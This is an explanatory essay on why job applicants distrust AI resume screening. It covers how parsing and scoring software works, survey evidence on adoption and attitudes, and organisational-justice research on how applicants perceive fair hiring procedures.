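# Job applicants' distrust of AI resume screening, and what transparency does about it

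## How software reads, scores and rejects resumes

In resume screening, an employer decides from written applications alone whom to consider further. Recruiters used to read the applications themselves, but employers who receive hundreds for a post now often leave much of the reading to software. The software turns each resume into a database record, compares the record with the job and gives it a score. Some employers also let the software issue the rejections. In a 2026 survey by the job site Monster, reported by the trade news site HR Dive, 77% of 1,001 US job seekers worried that a filter would drop their resume before a person saw it. Employers, researchers and lawmakers have proposed transparency as the remedy, which can mean anything from one line in a job advertisement to a written reason for each rejection. What an employer could truthfully tell an applicant depends on how the software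 works.

Most resume-processing software is part of an applicant tracking system, the program an employer uses to store applications, track their progress and send emails. Such a system need not contain any AI, and a small firm may use one for little more than storage. The system may also parse and screen resumes. Resume parsing turns the file into structured fields such as employers, dates, skills and certificates. Resume screening uses those fields to score, rank or filter applicants. Applicants see all of this as a single web form, which is one reason they tend to blame every disappointment on the same cause.

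### From a file to a record

A resume usually arrives as a PDF or a Word document. A PDF stores pieces of text with their positions on the page, but often doesn't mark the order in which to read them. So the parser has to extract the text and then work out the reading order.

In *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in detail the parser they built, which runs in the hiring system of the Chinese company Alibaba. The parser converts every file to PDF and extracts the stored text with its coordinates. It then runs optical character recognition, which reads text from images, on any region of the page that the stored text does not cover. This catches a name or phone number that the applicant placed inside a graphic. The resulting text is complete but has no reading order.

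Software can easily put the text of a one-column resume in order by sorting it from top to bottom, but Zhu and colleagues found that about 20% of resumes have several columns. A parser that reads such a page straight across joins each line of the sidebar to the line of job history beside it. *End-to-End Resume Parsing and Finding Candidates for a Job Description using BERT* (2019) addresses this with hand-written rules about the spacing of words across the page. Alibaba's engineers instead drew boxes around the sidebars and main columns of about 500 resumes, trained an image-detection model on them, and had the software read each box separately.

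General-purpose tools still misread documents. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them on about 2,000 pages from insurers, financial firms and governments. On a measure that covers dropped text, invented text and wrong reading order, the best tool scored only about 90%. The researchers work for a company that sells the parser that came first overall, and the pages were not resumes, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how well such tools read resumes.

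Once the text is in a sensible order, the parser splits it into sections, generally by looking for headings. *Competence-Level Prediction and Resume & Job Description Matching Using Context-Aware Transformer Models* (2020) describes a parser that uses only text patterns to split each resume into profile, education, work experience, activities, skills and "others". In a check of 200 resumes, it split 97% correctly. In the same data, 98% of resumes had a work experience section, but only 37% had one for skills. Software that looked for skills only under a skills heading would therefore find none for most applicants.

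The software then identifies individual facts. Older parsers combine text patterns with models that label pieces of text as people, organisations or dates. Newer ones use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Alibaba's parser sends the text to a small language model three times in parallel, once for contact details, once for jobs and once for education. For long job descriptions, the model returns only line numbers and the software copies those lines from the original, so the model cannot reword them. Finally, rules put dates into one format and remove any job whose employer and title do not appear in the source, because language models sometimes invent entries.

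Different people also use different words for the same thing, so the parser tries to map what it finds to a list of standard terms. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) shows the skills that a parser extracted from a data scientist's resume. The parser belongs to the researchers' employer, the hiring-software vendor Eightfold. The cleaned list still contains both "Machine Learning" and "ML". A scorer that counted entries would count that skill twice, and would give no credit to an applicant whose phrase for it was missing from the standard terms.

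### From a record to a score

The oldest way to match a resume to a job is to count keywords. The employer lists terms, and the software checks which ones appear. Many applicants write with this in mind. In Monster's *Application Black Box Report*, a February 2026 survey of 1,002 employed US workers, 40% said they add keywords from the job description most of the time, and another 36% said they sometimes do. Monster sells resume services, so it stands to gain when applicants worry about screening. Keyword matching is crude, but anyone can check the result afterwards, because a term either appears in the resume or doesn't.

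Learned similarity compares texts by meaning instead of spelling. A model converts the resume and the job description into long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the score measures how close the two lists are. "Wages" then counts as close to "payroll", but no single word accounts for the score. Other vendors train a model on past hiring. Eightfold's model gives each pairing of applicant and job a score from 1 to 5. When Anzenberg and colleagues tested it, they counted applicants as successes if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. This measures how well the scores match employers' earlier choices, not how well anyone did the job.

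A language model can also score resumes directly. In their published sample prompt, Anzenberg and colleagues tell the model to act as a neutral evaluator, apply six criteria (relevant experience, industry, skills, length and seniority of experience, job titles, education), reason step by step, and not judge by nationality, race, gender or similar attributes. The model then returns a final score. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) did the same with a scale from 1 to 10 in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*. Studies disagree about whether such scores treat groups alike, even for the same model. Iso and colleagues saw no clear racial bias in GPT-4o, but Anzenberg and colleagues, who sell a competing product, found large racial gaps in it.

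Once the software has scored the applicants, it can rank them. A recruiter may then read from the top and stop when there are enough people to interview, leaving the three-hundredth application unread even though no rule rejected it. Or the employer can set a cut-off score. According to *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, high scorers may go on to an interview, and applications below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter can review them. According to the ICO's *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes*, employers tend to automate early, before anyone has spoken to the applicant, and for graduate or early-career posts and those that traditionally draw many applications.

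The employer sets the cut-off, and the same rule can let through different shares of applicants depending on the model. Anzenberg and colleagues selected everyone at or above each model's median score. From the same pool, this let through about 68% of applicants with GPT-4o's scores and between 52% and 56% with Llama 4 Maverick's. Both shares are above half because the scores are coarse and many applicants share the median.

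### Ana's application

In a hypothetical example, Ana applies for a job in a payroll department. The employer's software awards 8 points for each year of payroll experience, up to 40, plus 10 points for each of four skills and 20 for a payroll certificate. It automatically rejects anyone who scores below 70. Ana has five years' experience across two jobs, three of the four skills, and the certificate.

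Her resume has two columns, with the jobs on the right and the certificate in a sidebar on the left. The parser reads straight across both. The dates of her earlier job end up in an unrelated line, and the parser drops them, leaving only two years of experience. The certificate's name runs into an employer's address and matches nothing on the list. The software still finds her skills because it searches for those words anywhere in the text.

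| | Rule | Ana's true record | The parsed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll experience | 8 points a year, at most 40 | 5 years: 40 | 2 years: 16 |
| Skills | 10 points for each of four | 3 skills: 30 | 3 skills: 30 |
| Certificate | 20 points | yes: 20 | not found: 0 |
| Total | cut-off 70 | 90 | 46 |

The missing years alone would have left Ana at 66 and out, whereas with only the certificate missing she would have scored exactly 70 and gone through. Ana doesn't know about either mistake. She receives a polite email and concludes that an AI rejected her, though the scoring step was simple addition. If the employer's system wrote a reason from the stored record, the email would wrongly tell her that she has too little payroll experience and no certificate.

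### Parsing errors, scoring errors and knockout questions

Ana's problem is a parsing error, meaning that the record does not match her resume. To measure how common such errors are, Zhu and colleagues ran several parsers on 100 real resumes from Alibaba's hiring system. They graded them with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of extracted fields that are right) and recall (the share of true fields that the parser finds). Bello, a commercial parser that they describe as widely used in industry, scored 0.817 overall, with 0.879 on dates, 0.769 on names of employers, job titles and schools, and 0.500 on long descriptions of jobs and studies. Alibaba's own parser scored 0.964 overall and 0.846 on the long descriptions. Its makers ran the test, on a small set of resumes in mixed Chinese and English, so the exact figures may not apply to an employer in Ohio. Still,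 the gap between the two working products is large, and applicants have no way of knowing which sort an employer bought.

Their results also suggest that Ana's case is not typical. When the team switched off the step that puts columns in order and tested on synthetic resumes, accuracy on long descriptions fell from 0.858 to 0.758, while accuracy on dates fell only from 0.897 to 0.892. So a complicated layout mostly scrambles the prose in which people describe their work, though it can also lose years, as in Ana's case.

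Software can miss skills whatever a resume's layout. *JobMatchAI* (2026) tested a skill extractor on 45 labelled resumes. The skills it reported were nearly always correct (precision 0.94), but it found only about one skill in eight (recall 0.12). Anyone who checked only the reported skills would see few errors and could overlook the missing ones. The developers found that the missing skills limited the matching that followed.

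Applicants notice some failures. In Monster's survey, 61% had encountered an upload error or another technical problem on a career site, and 58% named retyping information already in their resume among the most frustrating parts of applying. When the form is pre-filled with the parser's output, this step is also the applicant's only chance to correct the record, but Ana's employer did not show her the parser's output.

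In a scoring error, by contrast, the software has the correct record but misjudges it. If the parser had read Ana's page perfectly, but her earlier post had been titled "wages clerk" and the software counted only titles containing the word "payroll", she would get credit for two years, score 66 and still lose the job. Scoring errors can be harder to pin down with language models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports an experiment that reworded resumes while holding the applicant's competence fixed. Even the models that were best at ranking stronger applicants higher reversed a large fraction of their decisions. The experiment was a controlled, pilot-scale test of models that anyone can download, not of commercial screening products.

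Knockout questions are yes-or-no items on an application form, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or can work weekends. A fixed rule rejects anyone who gives a wrong answer. It involves no parsing, scoring or model, and employers could apply it to a paper form. To the applicant, a knockout looks much like any other automated rejection, especially when the email arrives within minutes at two in the morning.

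These cases need different remedies. Ana needs someone to correct her record, after which the existing rule would pass her comfortably. The "wages clerk" needs the rule changed, since resubmitting the same file would not help her. Someone who answered a knockout question truthfully can only object that the requirement is unreasonable. An applicant who blames "the AI" in all of these cases is asking for the right kind of help in perhaps one or two of them.

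### How many employers use it

Estimates of AI use in hiring vary widely, partly because those who publish them often sell something. SHRM, the main American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM lists resume parsing among the routine uses. It gives its sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. It sells courses on AI but not screening software.

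Vendors report much higher use of AI. In a June 2026 survey of US hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells a resume builder, 87% used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% used it to screen resumes, though the stated sample is 1,500 in the text and 1,000 in the methodology. Hirevue, which makes interviewing and assessment software, surveyed over 3,100 hiring managers worldwide for its *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) and reported that 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily. These figures do not strictly contradict SHRM's, because a manager who pastes one resume into a chatbot counts as a user in a survey of managers, even if the organisation has no screening software. SHRM's 27% for recruiting is the better starting point for estimating how many employers routinely use AI on resumes. It also covers job advertisements and interview scheduling, so the share for resumes alone is presumably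 lower.

Employers can also understate their use of automated decisions. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most of the employers thought that their tools only supported decisions. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding can't show what percentage of employers do this. But it suggests some doubt is warranted when employers answer "no" to a survey question about automated rejection.

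In a 2026 Canadian survey, 86% of job seekers blamed AI, while 15% of employers said they used it on resumes. The first figure counts people and the second counts employers, and one person may apply to many employers. If 15% of employers screen with AI and someone applies to twenty of them at random, the chance of meeting at least one that does is 1 − 0.85<sup>20</sup>, or about 96%. Large employers use AI more and also receive more applications, which pushes the chance higher. A job seeker who believes that AI has judged her at some point in her search is therefore probably right, but on the same figures she would probably be wrong to blame it for a particular rejection, since only about three of the twenty employers use it at all.

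The 15% figure is shaky. In a Harris Poll of more than 500 Canadian employers, commissioned by the staffing firm Express and reported by Benefits Canada, over half said they used generative AI to screen applicants and review resumes. Differences in wording may explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it; researchers at Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) found that how one defines AI changes how widely adopted it appears. The size of the gap between belief and use will remain uncertain until somebody counts what employers' systems do instead of asking employers.

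### How to read the experiments

Surveys like these cannot show whether telling applicants more would change anything, because they only record what people report. Researchers test that with experiments, mostly of four designs.

The most common study design is the vignette experiment, in which people read different versions of a scenario and rate them. Half the participants might read that a recruiter reviewed Ana's resume and half that software did, before all of them rate how fair the procedure was. Because the versions are assigned at random, a reliable difference in the ratings must come from the wording. Vignettes are cheap to run and can test the effect of a single sentence. But the participants are imagining a rejection, often for a small fee, and their ratings measure only perceived fairness, so a false explanation of Ana's rejection could still be rated very fair.

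In a conjoint experiment, people choose between imaginary jobs, usually two at a time, whose features vary independently at random, such as pay, commute, who screens the resumes and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. This lets the researcher estimate how much each feature affects the choice and compare the effect of an appeal with that of, say, a higher salary. The design corrects a weakness of single ratings, in which everybody may favour transparency because they give up nothing by doing so, but the choices are still hypothetical.

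In paid-choice experiments, participants complete a task, choose whether a person or an algorithm will evaluate it, and earn more if the evaluation goes well. These experiments can show that someone who claims to dislike algorithms will still choose one when it pays better, which a rating would miss. However, the sums are small, and a ten-minute task is a poor substitute for a career.

Field experiments give the best evidence about how applicants behave. An employer or job site randomly varies what actual applicants see, such as whether the advertisement mentions AI screening, and records who applies, who finishes the form and who accepts an offer. But each experiment covers only one employer or site, and it seldom shows why people acted as they did. An applicant who closes the page may have been put off by the software, the salary or the length of the form.

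## What makes a hiring procedure fair to the person judged

Researchers who ask participants to rate the fairness of a hiring procedure borrow their questions from organisational justice, the branch of psychology that studies how people react to decisions about pay, promotion, redundancy and jobs. The field is decades older than AI resume screening. Its researchers use "justice" and "fairness" interchangeably, usually to mean what people perceive as fair. According to *Organizational Justice* (Colquitt, 2012), hundreds of studies have shown that judging a decision unfair is different from disliking it. An applicant can therefore resent a rejection and still think the employer treated her properly, which matters to an employer that has to reject almost everybody.

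### Four kinds of fairness in one letter

Suppose that the payroll employer whose software misread Ana's resume sends her this email:

> Dear Ana, thank you for applying. We scored every application against the same criteria. Yours fell below the level for an interview because it showed two years of payroll experience and no certificate. We know how much work goes into an application, and we are sorry to disappoint you.

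Distributive fairness is the fairness of the result. In the 1960s the psychologist J. Stacy Adams proposed that people compare their own ratio of rewards to contributions with other people's. Later researchers added that equal shares or need can be the right standard in some settings, so Colquitt defines distributive fairness as the degree to which a decision follows the standard that suits its setting. In hiring, that standard is normally merit. Ana's true record is worth 90 points, but an applicant with 75 gets an interview and she doesn't, so the result is unfair by the employer's own measure.

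Procedural fairness concerns how the employer reached the result. The employer applied the same rule to everyone, but it relied on a wrong record and gave Ana no chance to check it.

While studying recruitment in the 1980s, Robert Bies and Joseph Moag noticed that people also judge how others treat them during a procedure. Jerald Greenberg later divided this into interpersonal fairness, which covers politeness and respect, and informational fairness, which covers honest and adequate explanation. The email is courteous, so Ana has little reason to complain about interpersonal fairness. Its explanation is specific and prompt but false, which Ana will notice because she knows her own career. If the employer had written only that other applicants were a closer match, she could not have known whether that was true. Gilliland and colleagues found in 2001 that wording of this kind in rejection letters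 can change how applicants react.

People distinguish the four kinds of fairness, but imperfectly. When Colquitt tested a questionnaire on two separate samples, a model with four kinds of fairness fitted the answers better than models with one, two or three. But studies using his scales typically find correlations in the 0.50s between distributive and procedural ratings, and in the 0.60s between procedural and informational ones. Some of that overlap is probably real, since employers who are careful about one kind of fairness tend to be careful about the others. People who like the tone of a letter may also think better of the decision and the procedure behind it.

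The kinds of fairness also seem to affect different attitudes. Colquitt describes a 1989 survey of manufacturing plant employees about their latest pay rise. The perceived fairness of the amount best predicted their satisfaction with their pay, while the perceived fairness of the procedure best predicted their trust in their supervisor and commitment to the organisation. If applicants react similarly, explaining the screening procedure better may improve what they think of the employer without making them much happier about a rejection.

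### Leventhal's six criteria

*What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (Leventhal, 1980) lists six criteria by which people judge how someone allocates rewards: consistency, freedom from bias, accuracy, correctability, representation of those affected, and ethics. It is easier to check a screening system against these criteria than against the vague term "fair procedure".

Consistency means applying the same standards to all applicants and over time. Software has an advantage here because it scores the three-hundredth resume by the same rule as the first, without getting tired or hungry. But a consistent rule can still treat equal applicants unequally. Ana would have passed if her resume had used a one-column layout, and rewording a resume can change a language model's decision about it. An employer that switches to a new model halfway through the hiring season also changes its standard,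 perhaps without noticing.

Freedom from bias means that neither self-interest nor prejudice influences the decision. Software has no personal interest in who is hired, but a model trained on an employer's past choices may reproduce the preferences behind them. Tests of language models for racial bias have also given conflicting results, so it is unclear whether AI screening is less biased than human screening.

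Accuracy requires basing the decision on correct information. Software that parses resumes adds a source of error that is absent when a recruiter reads the original, though recruiters also skim and misread.

Correctability means that somebody can change a wrong decision. Software makes this technically easier, since an employer can fix Ana's record and score it again in a second. In practice it may make correction harder, because Ana doesn't know what the record contains, and if the software issued the rejection, perhaps no one at the company has ever looked at her application.

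The criterion of representation is met when the procedure reflects the concerns of the people it affects. Applicants rarely had a say in how recruiters read resumes, so automation takes little away from them, but it may move some choices from the employer to a software vendor whom applicants can't identify. Finally, the procedure must meet ordinary moral standards, such as not deceiving applicants. An employer that lets software reject people and then writes that "our team carefully reviewed your application" violates this standard, however good the scores are.

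### Gilliland's ten rules for hiring

Leventhal was writing about allocation of every kind. Stephen Gilliland, a psychologist who studies hiring, wrote ten rules for employers in *The Perceived Fairness of Selection Systems* (1993). The table shows how automated resume screening is likely to affect each rule, compared with a recruiter who reads the resumes.

| Rule | What applicants expect | Likely effect of automated screening |
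|---|---|---|
| Job-relatedness | The employer assesses something the job requires | Better if the employer writes criteria from the duties of the job; hard to judge if a model learned from past hiring |
| Chance to perform | They can show what they are able to do | Worse for anyone whose strengths the parser drops or the scorer ignores |
| Reconsideration | They can ask for a second look | Often worse, because no person knows the case |
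| Consistency | Everyone faces the same procedure | Better for the rule itself, but layout and wording can change the score |
| Feedback | They hear back soon and learn something | Faster; more informative only if the employer sends more than the result |
| Information about the procedure | The employer explains how it selects people, and why that way | Easier with a points rule, harder with a language model |
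| Honesty | The employer tells the truth | Worse if the employer hides the software or repeats its errors as reasons |
| Manner of the staff | The people they deal with are warm and respectful | Less contact, so less warmth and also less rudeness |
| Two-way communication | They can ask questions and give their views | Worse where a form replaces a conversation |
| Propriety of questions | Nobody asks improper or prejudiced questions | Better if the employer checks a fixed form; a model may still infer private facts |

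Some of these losses look smaller when the software is compared with a recruiter. Even before employers automated screening, applicants could not talk with the person reading their resumes, and a recruiter who stopped at the fiftieth of three hundred applications gave the other two hundred and fifty people no chance to perform. Software that scores all three hundred gives them that chance. The losses are much greater if the employer uses the software to drop a stage at which applicants used to speak to somebody, such as a ten-minute phone call. The rules also conflict. A recruiter who lets Ana explain a gap in her dates improves two-way communication but makes the procedure less consistent, unless the recruiter calls everyone.

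### Why people care about procedure

Gilliland's rules do not explain why applicants want these things. Someone might want a second look because it could get her the job, or because being refused one is insulting. These reasons lead to different advice for an employer whose software is improving.

On the instrumental account, people value a fair procedure because it helps to get the right result. The account goes back to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975), a study of legal disputes. The book distinguished process control, the chance to present one's evidence, from decision control, a say in the verdict, and found that people thought a procedure fair when they could make their case. Evidence is useful to litigants because it may help them win. Likewise, Ana would value a chance to correct her record because the correction would bring her an interview. This account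 does not require her to want accuracy for everybody. An unqualified applicant has no reason to welcome a more accurate screen, since he may need an error to get an interview.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler's relational account, set out in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), holds that people read a procedure as a sign of their standing. An authority that listens to someone shows that her views matter, and she may value this even when the decision goes against her. The account fits employees, citizens and family members better than applicants, who do not yet belong to the organisation judging them. But because applicants hope to join, they have reason to look for signs of how the organisation treats its employees.

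Researchers can separate the two accounts by giving people a chance to speak that cannot improve the result. Robert Folger came close to this in a 1977 experiment on pay that varied whether participants could voice an opinion and whether their outcomes improved. Voice reduced their sense of injustice even when it did not improve what they got. That is hard to explain if people value voice only for its results, although participants may have hoped that speaking would help.

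In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value a say that cannot change the result. They gave 179 students a task with a performance goal set by the experimenter. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was fixed, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. The students' sense of control explained some of the effect of voice, though not all of it. The extra benefit of speaking early fits the instrumental account, that people want a say so they can influence the result. The benefit of speaking too late fits the relational account, that they want to be treated with respect. The students had little at stake in this laboratory task, and someone who needs a job may care more about the result and less about being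 heard.

Survey evidence gives less support to the relational explanation. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* reports a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting at their workplace. Workers who had a voice thought the procedure fairer because it gave them control, and the survey did not confirm any separate benefit from simply expressing their views. With so few workers, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) also review a third explanation, the moral virtues model, in which people care about fairness because they think it is right. This would explain why someone with a secure job can be angry about how an employer treats applicants she has never met.

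The instrumental and relational accounts predict different effects of making screening software more accurate. Suppose an appeal corrects half of all wrongful rejections. If the software wrongly rejects 30 of every 100 qualified applicants, the appeal rescues 15. If it wrongly rejects 10, the appeal rescues 5, and if it makes no errors, the appeal rescues nobody. On the instrumental account, applicants who know these figures should value the appeal about a third as much when 10 are wrongly rejected as when 30 are, and an employer with excellent software could drop the appeal with little loss. On the relational account, its value should barely change, because the employer shows the same respect by offering it. If people have both motives, its value should fall partway and then level off. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) varied the error rate in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring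 only for error correction?* and found that job seekers did not value an appeal more when the rate was higher.

Applicants can respond to a procedure's accuracy only if they know about it and believe it. An employer that halved its errors without telling applicants would wrongly reject fewer people, which is a good reason to do it, but it should not expect the applicants it still rejects to think better of the procedure.

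### Attraction to the employer, and the effect of a rejection

Employers also have reasons to care about these ratings. Hausknecht, Day and Thomas (2004) noted in *Applicant Reactions to Selection Procedures* that applicants who dislike a procedure might decline an offer, warn others off, file a legal complaint, or stop buying the company's products. They combined 86 independent samples, with 48,750 participants in total, and found that applicants who thought better of the procedure also viewed the employer more favourably and said they were more likely to accept an offer and recommend the employer to others.

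These are correlations between things that people report. Someone who already admires a company may see its hiring procedure as fairer, and applicants who do well on a test tend to think better of it. Applicants who say they would accept an offer may also not yet have one to decide on. The meta-analysis is good evidence that perceived fairness and attraction to an employer go together, but much weaker evidence that making a procedure seem fairer would attract applicants.

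In *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed results from 45 independent samples, in settings including layoffs, pay freezes and smoking bans. The fairness of the procedure affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad, and people reacted worst when a bad outcome came from an unfair procedure.

In one experiment in the review, Greenberg paid people for clerical work either in proportion to their performance or unfairly. He separately varied how valid the performance measure was and how considerately the experimenter treated them, then recorded how much money they stole. Participants stole most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. Theft is a more convincing measure than a five-point scale because participants had no reason to think they were being asked about fairness.

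*Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity* (1994) covers job loss, which is closer to rejection. Its three studies covered people who had lost their jobs, colleagues who had kept theirs, and employees who knew they would soon be out. People who thought the procedure was unfair reacted worse the more severe the outcome seemed, while severity made no difference to those who thought it was fair.

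Folger's explanation for this pattern suits resume screening well. People who lose out imagine what would have happened if the decision-maker had acted properly, and they resent the loss most when they can picture themselves winning. Ana can easily picture a recruiter glancing at her sidebar and seeing the certificate. An applicant who believes the procedure was sound finds it harder to imagine a different outcome. Brockner and Wiesenfeld list four possible explanations, including this one and the instrumental and relational accounts, and do not choose between them.

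The table in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review covers only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, so its 45 samples do not show how often researchers looked for the pattern and failed to find it. They did not do a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different things, so the review gives no average effect size. But the pattern appeared in American, German, Dutch and Hong Kong samples, and with outcomes as different as theft and trust in management, so it is unlikely to be the result of one particular method.

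Procedure and outcome also interact in hiring. Gilliland (1994), in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to a Selection System*, selected or rejected 260 students for paid work and found that the effect of a job-related selection procedure on their perceptions depended on whether they got the job. In *Applicant Reactions to Artificial Intelligence Selection Systems*, an experiment from the University of Maryland, participants in a hiring scenario learned that either a person or an AI had hired or rejected them. The combination of decision-maker and outcome affected their ratings on several of Gilliland's rules, including job-relatedness, the chance to perform, reconsideration and feedback. If 300 people apply for one job, 299 are rejected, so nearly everyone screened gets the outcome for which procedure matters most.

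The exception is how people judge themselves. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found a few studies with the opposite pattern, mostly on self-evaluation, and Brockner returned to it in *High procedural fairness*. In this pattern, the outcome affects people's opinion of themselves more when the procedure is fair. An applicant rejected by a careful and accurate employer learns something unwelcome about herself. If she believes that a crude filter threw out her resume, she has a reason not to think less of herself. Job seekers may blame AI partly to protect their self-esteem, though the studies in the review were not about AI and can't confirm this. An employer that convinces applicants its screening is fair may therefore improve its own reputation while lowering the self-esteem of those it rejects.

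### Fair and judged fair

All of this research measures perceived fairness. Brockner and Wiesenfeld state in a footnote that they are not concerned with an objective definition of justice, and *How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly?* (2015) separates the rules people use as standards from the judgments they form with them. A person can apply a sensible rule and still judge wrongly because she doesn't know what the employer did.

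A procedure can be fair without seeming so. Suppose an employer replaces its recruiters with software that reads every layout correctly, ignores names and addresses, scores only what the job requires, and wrongly rejects half as many qualified people. The software is more consistent, less biased and more accurate than the recruiters. Yet in four experiments reported in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023), people in the role of applicants rated hiring by algorithm as less fair than hiring by a person, or by a person with an algorithm's help, even when the result was in their favour. Applicants who distrust this employer's software would not necessarily be mistaken. They can't see its error rate, and if being heard is part of fairness, as the relational account suggests, the software lacks something a recruiter could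 offer. But applicants whom the recruiters would have wrongly rejected are better off with the software, even if they rate it as less fair.

A procedure can also seem fair when it isn't. Suppose a recruiter rejects Ana because of the same misread record, in a kind email that explains that other applicants' experience was a closer match and invites her to call. On the phone, Ana talks about her work for ten minutes. The recruiter listens and thanks her, but never reopens the file. Going by the students who spoke too late to change their goal, Ana will probably think this fairer than a rejection with no chance to reply. But her record still shows two years of experience and no certificate, and the applicant with 75 points still has the interview.

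## What applicants distrust, and whether it changes what they do

To say that Ana, the payroll applicant whose resume the software misread, "distrusts AI" could mean several things.

Trust is an applicant's willingness to let a system judge her. Ana may distrust the software, wanting to keep her resume away from it because she expects it to get her wrong. She would be right, since this software is not trustworthy with two-column resumes. She may distrust the employer, believing that the software reads resumes well enough but that the company bought it to save money and doesn't care which applicants it loses. She may think the procedure is unfair because nobody let her check the record, yet accept that the software usually picks good people. Or she may show algorithm aversion, meaning she would choose a recruiter over software even if the software judged her as well or better.

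An employer could fix one of these without fixing the others. For example, a better parser would make the software more trustworthy without changing Ana's opinion of the company's motives, while a friendly phone call might improve her opinion of the company even if the parser stayed as bad as before.

Algorithm aversion is the hardest of the four to establish, because researchers need to know how well both the software and the recruiter perform. An applicant who avoids software that makes more mistakes than a recruiter is just being prudent. In practice, many researchers use the term for any preference for a person over software.

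### What the polls asked

YouGov (2026) asked British adults whether it is acceptable for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles". According to The Global Recruiter's *Majority think AI job sift is 'unacceptable'* (2026), 64% said it was unacceptable and 26% acceptable. Approval was higher in middle-class households (30%) than in working-class ones (20%). TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* gives the sample as 4,926 adults, surveyed on 30 July 2026, so the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points either way.

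The mild wording, AI that "helps", leaves room for a recruiter to decide, so the objection is not confined to automatic rejection. But the question offers no alternative to AI. Some respondents may have imagined a recruiter who reads every application with care, and others a recruiter who gives up after fifty. The poll therefore shows disapproval but doesn't establish algorithm aversion. YouGov also asked that day about interviews, and 70% wanted theirs face to face, against 16% by video and 6% by telephone, so part of the objection to AI may be to being hired at a distance.

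People also have doubts about AI in general. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a survey of 2,000 UK adults in April 2026, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies. This is lower than YouGov's 64%, which may mean that people mind AI more when it screens applications. However, the King's survey let people answer "neither agree nor disagree", and about a quarter did.

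Other 2026 figures come from companies with a commercial interest in hiring. The Global Recruiter's *Less than one in four people think AI to screen and select* (2026) reports a finding by ThriveMap, which sells pre-hire assessments, that fewer than one in four people in the UK think it fair to use AI to screen and select applicants. That is close to YouGov's 26%, though ThriveMap asked about fairness and YouGov about acceptability. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) cites figures from Greenhouse, a hiring-software vendor, in which 46% of applicants said their faith in the hiring process had decreased. Axios doesn't give the sample or the question.

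The Greenhouse question covers hiring as a whole, where much has changed besides AI. In the same article, the recruiting firm Ashby puts applications per hire at about 291, up from about 100 in early 2021, so an average applicant's chance of getting a given job has fallen by nearly two thirds. Greenhouse also estimates that companies aren't actively trying to fill 18% to 22% of the jobs posted in a typical quarter. Gorick Ng, a career adviser at Harvard, told Axios that applicants now assume every posting is fake and every rejection automated. Someone who has sent two hundred applications and heard nothing has reason to distrust employers even if no software scored her.

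### Screening by software and screening by a person

Unlike the polls, vignette experiments compare the software with a human screener. In the first study in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, 249 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined applying for a job that suited them. Some read that the hiring manager would screen the resumes, some that an algorithm would pick people for interview without the manager's involvement, and the rest that the manager would have an algorithm's help. They rated the fairness of the process from 0 to 10. The manager alone averaged 7.95, the manager with an algorithm 4.97 and the algorithm alone 3.79. Adding a manager to the algorithm closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between the algorithm alone and the manager alone.

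Participants agreed much more about the manager than about the algorithm. The standard deviation of their answers, a measure of spread, was 1.85 for the manager alone and close to 3 in both groups with an algorithm. A fair number of participants must have found the algorithm acceptable, while others rated it very low.

In the second study, 272 participants received an email that either shortlisted or rejected them, and only then learned whether a manager or an algorithm had decided. Being shortlisted raised their ratings of the process, but people shortlisted by the algorithm still rated it only 5.11, compared with 7.30 among those shortlisted by the manager. The ratings from people the algorithm shortlisted did not differ reliably from those of people the manager rejected.

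The researchers deliberately did not explain how the algorithm worked, because vendors rarely tell applicants. Participants had to imagine it for themselves, and many probably pictured a crude keyword counter. About two in five people recruited for the first study failed its attention checks, though the results were similar with them included.

Noble, Foster and Craig (2021) compared separate aspects of fairness in automated and human screening, using six vignettes and 360 participants. Automated screening violated most of the procedural rules, including the chance to perform and the chance of reconsideration, but it satisfied the rule of consistency. Participants also expected worse personal treatment from automated screening. These results are close to what Gilliland's ten rules would predict.

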